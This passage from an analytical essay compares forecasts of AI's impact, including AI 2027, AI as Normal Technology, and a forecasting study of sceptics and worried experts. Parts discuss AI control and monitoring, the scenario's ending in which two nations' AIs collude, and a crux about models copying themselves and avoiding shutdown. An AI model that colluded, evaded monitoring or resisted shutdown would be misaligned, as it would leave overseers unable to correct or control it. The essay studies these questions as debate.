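Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also holds back invention. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing itself, which was possible because losing a practice game does no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads to make the cars safer, but could put more cars on the road only once they were safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. Medical and social knowledge, for example, often requires experiments on people, which societies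 limit.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that their timelines are slow because effects lag behind capabilities, and that they do not predict capabilities will stall. They conclude that the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 was no evidence for their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would have been no evidence against it. Many of their supporters missed this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't need to revise their main claim after each product launch, but nobody can use those launches to test it.

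### Superintelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined, especially between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, and that people owe most of theirs to tools. A modern forecaster with polling data and a laptop has much the same brain as her distant ancestors but can do far more with it. AI also adds to what people can do, even as it competes with them, so the important question for Narayanan and Kapoor is whether people keep control of the power AI gives. They expect much of people's future work to be telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

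They also expect machines to overtake people by a wide margin in only a few areas. In chess, people lose to machines because they can't calculate enough. In medical research, the limit is often missing knowledge, which faster thinking does not supply, and some events are too random for anyone to predict well. As Narayanan puts it, "most tasks aren't like chess". He and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

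A critic writing in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that giving to charity is not plainly against one's interests, but that leaves them defending a narrower claim than most readers took from their essay.

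They argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of training a system to act on its makers' values. Auditors can examine a system before release, operators can monitor it as it runs, and people can limit its access to what its task requires. They compare this with phishing, where the best protection is software that filters incoming mail and warns about dangerous websites, because a program that refused to write deceptive emails would also get in the way of honest ones. In the guide, they say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expect dangerous faults to show up early, because a system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

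### *AI 2027* and its authors' reply

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published two weeks before the essay, reaches a very different future by these steps:

1. An AI company builds agents that are good at AI research and sets them to work inside the company.
2. The agents help to build better agents, and this continues until the company has superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence helps people to remove the remaining obstacles, such as slow bureaucracies and a shortage of robots.
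4. The United States and China race each other, so governments and armed forces adopt the systems before anyone knows that they are safe.

In the worst ending, each country relies on its own AI to defend it against the other's, but the two AIs make a deal with each other instead.

This chain of events could happen even if almost every hospital, court and factory were slow to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, makes this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that only three groups of adopters matter much: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies use their own products expertly and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about cautious hospitals therefore doesn't count against the first two steps, and they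 explicitly left military AI out of their essay. To argue against the second step, they need their bolder claim that AI research itself has to wait for the outside world.

The AI Futures Project rejects that claim with a different driving example. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so driverless cars took decades because they learned inefficiently, which might improve, rather than because of a fixed limit. The comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, but an AI system could also bring general experience to a new task. The argument is weaker for drug testing. A machine that learned everything possible from each patient might need fewer patients, but it would still have to wait to see whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years.

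The two sides also cite different evidence on how fast AI is spreading. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The first figure covers a much broader use than the second, and neither measures how often a chatbot's answer changed a patient's treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, nearly a year after OpenAI released them. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, because an official could take a country's tariff rates from a single session.

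The two teams also disagree about the limits of AI's abilities. The AI Futures Project grants that some events are partly random, but sees no reason why humans should already be near the limit of how well events can be predicted. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later beat them. The project also borrows a parody that uses the usual objections to "superintelligence" to argue that no machine can be larger than a person, because size has several dimensions too. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The parody answers the charge that the word "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't show how much power a superintelligent machine would have.

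The disagreement over control matters most for severity. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring can work while systems are near the human level, and in its own scenario such methods gain valuable time. It doubts that they would work on far more capable systems. The CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, because a clever enemy inside the organisation can work around the rules. The AI Futures Project also doubts that companies will test as carefully as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after what the Project describes as an untested update, and its owners soon put it back in service. One chatbot's failure is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it counts against the assumption that companies will catch faulty systems on minor tasks before they reach millions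 of people.

### What both teams accept

In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They used "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and work together at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They agreed on five factual points:

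1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology and spread gradually.
2. If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.
3. AI systems will probably match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and even at the end of that year AI might still fail at booking a flight on an ordinary website.
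5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The third prediction is coming true quickly. The statement named ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, among the tests that AI might beat by 2027 or 2028. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported scores on its standard set-up of about 0.5% for the best model in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues accepted the fourth point "only barely". His median date for strong AGI was 2030, Eli Lifland's was 2035 and Thomas Larsen's was 2033. The teams also endorsed many of the same policies.

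Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores exaggerate AI's usefulness far more than the *AI 2027* team believes, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think strong AGI can emerge only through long use in the real world, while the *AI 2027* team expects it to come out of a laboratory. The teams also disagree about whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence, and whether people could control an unaligned superhuman system by monitoring it.

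### Whether the quarrel is about dates

The second point of agreement makes the dispute look like one about timing. Both teams think strong AGI within ten years would be an upheaval, but they disagree about whether it will come that soon. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this reading further. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions would be AGI or close to it, so on this reading he expects much the same outcome as his opponents but thinks it will take longer.

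Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about when strong AGI will arrive, but agreeing on a date would not settle how fast the change would be or whether people would stay in control. Suppose both teams knew that strong AGI would arrive in 2065. The AI Futures Project would still expect self-improvement to bring a sudden jump in ability, and monitoring to fail soon afterwards. The team writes that long timelines would only pass the problem on to their children. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect strong AGI to grow out of forty years of practical use, while firms, laws and habits adapted to each improvement. They would not expect a laboratory to own, at any point, a machine that the rest of the world had never learned to handle.

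The arrival date is still useful as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI in 2030 would show they were wrong. If strong AGI had not arrived by 2050, *AI 2027* would have been wrong about the date, but its account of what happens after AGI arrives would remain untested.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide that people struggle to find a middle position because each view is a connected account of how technology changes society, so combining parts of both risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two teams also disagree about what a good answer looks like. The *AI 2027* team asks what the world will be like in 2035 or 2045, and criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for offering no scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to someone who already holds the other view, because people's choices leave very different futures open. They also reject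 the label "sceptic", and place their expectations for jobs near the aggressive end of economists' predictions.

They are right that some beliefs can't be held together consistently, such as that the outside world limits all progress in AI and that a laboratory will build superintelligence on its own in three years. But they also write that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set without the other. One possible middle position is that AI will spread slowly through the economy, but nobody yet knows how to control a superhuman system. Someone who held it would worry less about mass unemployment than about the systems AI companies run internally.

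They also say that AI improving itself is not a crux for them, since better technical design would not remove bottlenecks in the outside world. Yet they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. That makes it a crux, though a weaker one than it is for their opponents. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, considers self-improvement the main thing that would make AI abnormal, and contrasts it with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets.

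### Capability and economic effect in 2026

In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, Thompson described American economic growth as still average, with unemployment below 5%. Radiology is the favourite example of a job that has outlasted predictions of its end. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models and employs more radiologists than before.

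Software is a harder test for the idea of slow effects, because programmers adopted AI early and the models are very good at code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). Perhaps the extra code makes the products better, or perhaps testing and deciding what to build now take up most of the time. Either way, much of the increase in coding does not carry through to releases and downloads, as one would expect from Narayanan's stages.

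Large companies show a similar gap. McKinsey, a consultancy, reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures given by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. That is fairly quick, but a firm can count as a user long before it reorganises anything.

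National averages can also hide effects on particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists who track AI's effect on American jobs, found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

Most of these figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the present. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues also agreed that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI exists. Both teams could have predicted average growth in 2026. In *AI 2027*, the early signs of an explosion appear inside the AI companies, where national statistics would not show them.

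### Acemoglu's ten years

Acemoglu, the economist who looks no further than ten years ahead, expects small effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that firms could profitably hand over within ten years, and the average saving in cost:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over the whole decade. He thought even this was probably too high, because the studies behind the estimated savings covered easy tasks with clear measures of success, so he lowered the figure to roughly 0.5%.

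The inputs describe the AI of about 2023, and better systems would raise them. If AI could affect 40% of tasks, half of those were worth handing over, and the saving doubled to 29%, the total would be 5.8%, nearly nine times the original estimate. Spread over ten years, that would still add less than 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. The result stays modest because the method counts only savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out new kinds of product and faster science, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years.

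If he is right, there will be no economic transformation before about 2034, which contradicts *AI 2027*. But his conclusion partly assumes that AI will not become capable of nearly every task by then. If strong AGI arrived in 2031, the first input to his estimate would be wrong, and the estimate could not be used to predict how an economy with strong AGI would behave.

American farming shows how much a ten-year estimate can miss. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* reports that only 4% of American farms had a tractor by 1920, but that mechanisation eventually raised the country's GDP by 8%. An economist in 1910 could have correctly estimated that tractors would have almost no effect over the next ten years, then wrongly concluded that they would never matter much. The example gives reason to expect late effects from AI, but not enormous ones, since an 8% gain over several decades is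 far from a singularity.

### Large effects that are good

Some people expect a change as large and fast as the one in *AI 2027* and dispute only that it would be harmful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* on the utopian view, in which AI brings runaway growth, speeds up science and perhaps makes people immortal. Kurzweil is close to this view, and so is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

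Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, quote that phrase as an example of writing that treats AGI as a solvent for human institutions, leaving only pure progress. They object to the size and speed of the predicted change, and their objection also applies to gloomy forecasts that need courts and parliaments to give way within a few years.

Andreessen's argument against the danger is weak. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that AI is not alive and so will not want to kill anyone. Like Searle, he assumes that AI would be dangerous only if it were malicious, but Eden points out that careful accounts of the risk are based on AI being indifferent to people.

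Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more careful case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expected this tenfold speedup even after allowing for the time that experiments and clinical trials take. If he is right, slow development would mean deaths that faster development could have prevented, and any weighing of the risks has to include them.

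But Amodei does not assume the outcome will be good. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and thinks it deeply unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to use it. Andreessen would agree with him about the size of the change and most of the benefits. They differ on how much could go wrong along the way, and achieving benefits such as a cure for cancer would not resolve that disagreement.

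## What sceptics and worried experts said when questioned together

The people in the earlier sections chose which parts of the singularity claim to discuss, so their views on the rest are often unclear. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 participants the same questions, one at a time. Half of them thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity, and the other half thought the danger serious. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

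### Eight weeks of argument

The study followed a larger one by the same institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. There, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record in short-term forecasting, put it at 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that many participants had never heard the main arguments for AI risk, and that few of the experts could make the case well.

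The second study was partly a response to this complaint. For the sceptical group, Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the worried group, they looked for people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, either AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. They began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

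Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, on an online forum and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. In each call, a sceptic and a worried expert summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

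This work changed few minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried experts lowered their forecasts, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups kept their opinions. At the end of the project, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written about itself. It is also not unusual for people in such projects to keep their opinions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed 13 joint projects with academic opponents. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41%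 gave a more complicated answer. The participants in the 2023 study had even less reason to change their minds, because the events that might settle their dispute had not happened yet.

### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

These are the medians for the main questions:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
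| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of a wider set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. A collapse short of extinction counted as an existential catastrophe if it began before 2100 and kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

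Suppose that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only once powerful AI exists. The chance of catastrophe, given that powerful AI arrives by 2100, is then the second row of the table divided by the first:

Sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Worried experts: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

The worried experts' figure is about 167 times the sceptics' before the division and about 170 times afterwards, so doubt about powerful AI explains none of the gap. The result is approximate because it is calculated from group medians, but even the most worried sceptic ended the study at 2%, below the least worried expert's 2.4%.

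On these figures the median sceptic resembles Clara, the imaginary forecaster in the first section who expects the machines this century and expects them to do little harm. But on the question about displacement, the sceptics' date of 2450 makes them more like Ben, who thinks the machines are a long way off. Both comparisons are fair, because "powerful AI" is a lower standard than superintelligence. A system could beat people in 96% of domains and still depend on them for the rest. Displacement is a much higher standard, since it requires AI to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals and plants in 2023. That is closer to what Good and Vinge had in mind, and the groups' median dates for it are 405 years apart.

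Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never" to the question about displacement, and the other eight gave a year. Rosenberg and colleagues take "never" to mean less than 50% likely ever to happen, which is a weaker claim than impossible. Most of the sceptics therefore disputed when displacement would happen rather than whether it would. Some participants did not think that displacement would necessarily be bad.

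The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay between powerful AI and displacement. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with driverless cars. Others thought that machines would take longer to master physical skills than thinking, and that they would need physical skills to gain control of resources. The sceptics also suspected that AI might run short of useful training data, or that people might decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but people would not use it widely. The worried experts put this at 4%.

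If displacement comes only in 2450, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is almost automatically low, so the two groups might disagree only about the date. The medians allow a rough test. The worried experts' median date was 2045, so a typical member of that group thought displacement by 2100 was at least 50% likely. If catastrophe can happen only after displacement, the group's 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100 implies a risk of 20% to 40% once displacement has happened. A sceptic who accepted that risk and disagreed only about timing would reach the sceptics' figure of 0.12% by giving displacement before 2100 a 0.3% to 0.6% chance. Someone whose median date is 2450 could hold that view, but they would have to be very confident that displacement won't happen before 2100. The sceptics' comments suggest that they also expected less harm. They argued that AI would have no particular reason to want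 people dead, that killing everyone is very hard, and that people would react to early signs of danger.

The two groups also disagreed about the speed of change. The median sceptic was 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100 but gave only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The highest estimate of that chance among the sceptics was 11.2%, below the worried experts' lowest of 15%. The sceptics' position is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capable machines will take decades to change the economy.

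But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that if the economy were growing that fast, AI must be under control, while others thought that AI capable of producing such growth could also do great harm. Optimists and pessimists often argue about whether growth will explode, but they could agree about that and still disagree about the danger.

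### What the thousand-year agreement covers

The two groups' estimates of harm were closest at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried experts. Both figures cover a wide set of outcomes, including extinction (through misuse of AI, an AI's intentions or an accident), the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups expected these outcomes at very different times.

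| When one of the outcomes happens | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

They also feared different outcomes. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of the 7.6% they gave to the whole set. The worried experts' medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, more than two-fifths of their 35% for the whole set. But the sceptics gave a higher probability to a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, at 4% by 2100 compared with the worried experts' 2%. So two participants could both have given the whole set a one in three chance, even if one was thinking mainly of widespread misery in 2600 and the other of human extinction in 2050.

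The sceptics' 30% is also less exact than it looks. It comes from their median of 70% for none of the outcomes happening, but their medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%. And no forecaster has a record of accuracy over anything close to a thousand years.

The agreement is still informative because it shows that the sceptics gave AI close to a one in three chance of eventually doing enormous damage. Their 0.12% alone would probably suggest that they thought AI safe. For many of them, the low number for 2100 reflects a view about which disasters are likely this century.

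### Why the best crux closes 5% of the gap

The researchers rated each crux by how much its answer could be expected to bring a sceptic's and a worried expert's views closer together. The highest-rated crux was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all outside a test environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried expert 25%.

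Rosenberg and colleagues examine the forecasts of one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a worried expert with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

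If the answer is yes, they will disagree more than they do now, because Yael's forecast will rise much further than Blake's. They will come closer only if it is no. To weigh the two results, the researchers combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities of a yes into a single figure of about 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than the present gap, a reduction of a little under 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues get 5.35% because they use a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

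The reduction is small partly for mathematical reasons. A consistent forecaster's present forecast must equal the average of her forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap between them would stay at 22.7 points, provided Blake did not become the more worried of the two. The expected gap shrinks only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than the combined figure implies.

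To close most of the gap, a crux would have to be an event that one side expects and the other does not, and both sides would have to agree on what it meant. Suppose Alice gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, and both think it will almost certainly follow if economic growth explodes by 2030 and will almost certainly not happen otherwise. They disagree only about growth, so in 2030 they will nearly agree about the risk. The real participants found no event like this. Even if METR reported all three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only to 1%, while the median worried expert's would be 25%.

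Most cruxes also mattered to only one side. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 2% and the sceptics' would not change. For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people who reason as it does. For the sceptics, this was the median superforecaster putting extinction at 5% or more, and for the worried experts, it was at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates. The researchers' change of mind would not affect the median sceptic at all. One sceptic wrote that the researchers' arguments had not convinced him so far, so he saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

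The 5% figure applies to one crux at a time. The researchers did not ask how participants' views would change if several surprising things happened together, and that change might be much larger. They also note that 2030 is a long way from 2100, and that someone may still find a better question.

### Different starting points

Since short-term events explained so little, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for deeper differences. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried experts started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived. They thought the extraordinary claim was that people would keep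 living safely beside machines much cleverer than themselves.

One worried expert noticed that people's starting point affects how they calculate the risk. The sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong before everyone dies and multiply their probabilities, while the worried experts tended to list the things that must go right before anyone is safe. If extinction requires four events, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If survival instead requires four events, each with a 95% chance given the ones before it, the risk of extinction is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two sides expect different outcomes if nothing special intervenes.

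The groups may also have understood this point least well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the worried experts had listed "many things must go right" first among their arguments, but that the sceptics left it out when they described those arguments.

The worried experts also gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously first. One reader of the summary doubted that this was a general difference in outlook, since the worried experts might accept long arguments about AI and reject them on every other subject. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen and can't just point to the record, as people who predict more of the same can.

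A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it did not help the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He wrote that if an argument fails to persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. His point would be stronger if those records covered similar questions. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting events seven months ahead carries over to predictions about 2100, though it may.

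### The limits of the study and the test of 2025

Each group had only 11 people, so one or two changes of mind could have moved a median noticeably. Rosenberg and colleagues also created part of the gap in the risk forecasts by recruiting sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and experts whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about opinion in general. The near-identical forecasts for powerful AI are more informative, because the researchers did not select participants for their views on that question.

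Even that agreement applies only to one kind of sceptic. Most of the sceptical group were superforecasters, and the researchers chose them for their low estimates of extinction risk and their careful reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith would have given powerful AI no chance of arriving, and nobody like them seems to have influenced the median much. The study shows that people can think an AI catastrophe very unlikely without doubting that powerful AI will arrive, but it doesn't show how many of the critics in this debate hold both views.

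The worried group came mostly through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. A different group of worried experts might have given other numbers and perhaps other reasons.

Some of the forecasts were also unstable. The researchers asked how participants would react if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the worried experts spent about ten minutes on the question, their median probability of existential catastrophe, given those incidents, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a later version, it was 17%, lower than their median at the start of the study. The incidents had raised their estimate the first time and slightly lowered it the second, so the small percentages for individual cruxes need to be read with caution.

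All of these opinions date from spring 2023, and AI has since improved faster than either superforecasters or experts expected. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Experimental systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a wider check in September 2025 found both groups had badly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that occurred.

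How much this should change the sceptics' dates depends on the kind of error they made. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad result to take 13 years, and it took three. If the sceptics' dates are all ten years too late, AI displaces humans in 2440 instead of 2450. If everything takes 3/13 as long as they expect, the date becomes roughly 2120. The experts expected the result to take eight years, and shortening the worried group's timeline to 3/8 of its length would move its date from 2045 to about 2031. One mathematics contest cannot show whether to subtract years or scale the whole timeline, but scaling would bring the sceptics' date close enough that some of today's children could live to see it.

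The underestimates are much weaker evidence about harm. A sceptic who learns that AI is progressing faster than she thought has good reason to expect powerful AI sooner. She may still put the chance of catastrophe once it exists at 0.13%, because no benchmark result tests that estimate. Her reasons for it, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the likelihood that people will react in time, have to be tested with other evidence.

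### A survey question and a podcast

Larger surveys cannot easily replace this kind of questioning, because their questions often combine or omit parts of the dispute. AI Impacts has directly asked AI researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, slightly more than half of respondents gave it about an even chance or better.

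That is a striking level of support for something close to Good's idea, but the question begins with "if". A researcher who thinks AI will never do nearly all research could still accept the argument and answer "quite likely". Another could expect fully automated research by 2040 but answer "unlikely" because she thinks experiments and factories will slow progress. The first researcher doubts arrival, but a newspaper would report her answer as belief in the intelligence explosion. The question measures opinion about speed, given very capable AI, and doesn't measure whether respondents think the result would be harmful.

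Public debate is even harder to interpret. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 working paper on the INSEAD business school's website, analyses arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. It compares the views of "doomers" and "boomers" by breaking their arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The paper describes the division as puzzling because both camps want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid a catastrophe.

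Podcast guests can choose which premises to defend and rarely have to give a probability for each. Participants in the 2023 study had to, and the results can be sorted under the same four headings. Some of the gap between 2045 and 2450 may be definitional, since several sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which fits poorly with a question about one displacing the other. The dispute over how soon AI will master the last few tasks is mostly factual. The largest disagreement is causal and concerns whether very capable machines would tend to develop goals that lead to human extinction.

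Moral premises seem to have mattered least in the 2023 study. The sceptics did not think extinction any less terrible than the worried experts did, and several objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

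## Critics who object to the attention the singularity gets

The participants in the 2023 study had agreed to spend weeks arguing about AI risk, but other critics think the subject already takes up too much time and money. These critics work on harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and bad working conditions, and their complaint is easy to mistake for a forecast about the singularity.

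### The harms they want people to look at

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, she accuses AI companies of promising utopia while they take artists' work and exploit the people who prepare their data. She cites a newspaper report on Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One said that five months of this work left him in such a state that he lost his family. She also mentions people the police wrongly accused because face recognition software misidentified them, and a student whose school wrongly accused her of handing in a machine-written essay.

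Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, also blames the pursuit of a "machine god" for making ordinary tools worse. Older speech-recognition programs misheard words but did not invent whole passages. Whisper, a large OpenAI model that transcribes and translates, sometimes invents them, and doctors use it for notes on patients. In one of her examples, it turned a remark about a necklace into a statement that a man with a "terror knife" had killed people.

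Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have examined why so many people want to build AGI. Their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, traces the goal to twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who want to build AGI, and that companies use the language of "safety" to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups.

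The label covers people who agree that AGI will arrive but disagree sharply about how severe the consequences will be. Torres says that "accelerationists" think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, while "doomers" fear that it will. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether such a broad label explains anything, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, may treat their target as more uniform than it is. Gebru answers that accelerationists and doomers are "two sides of the same coin" because both want money and talent to go to AGI.

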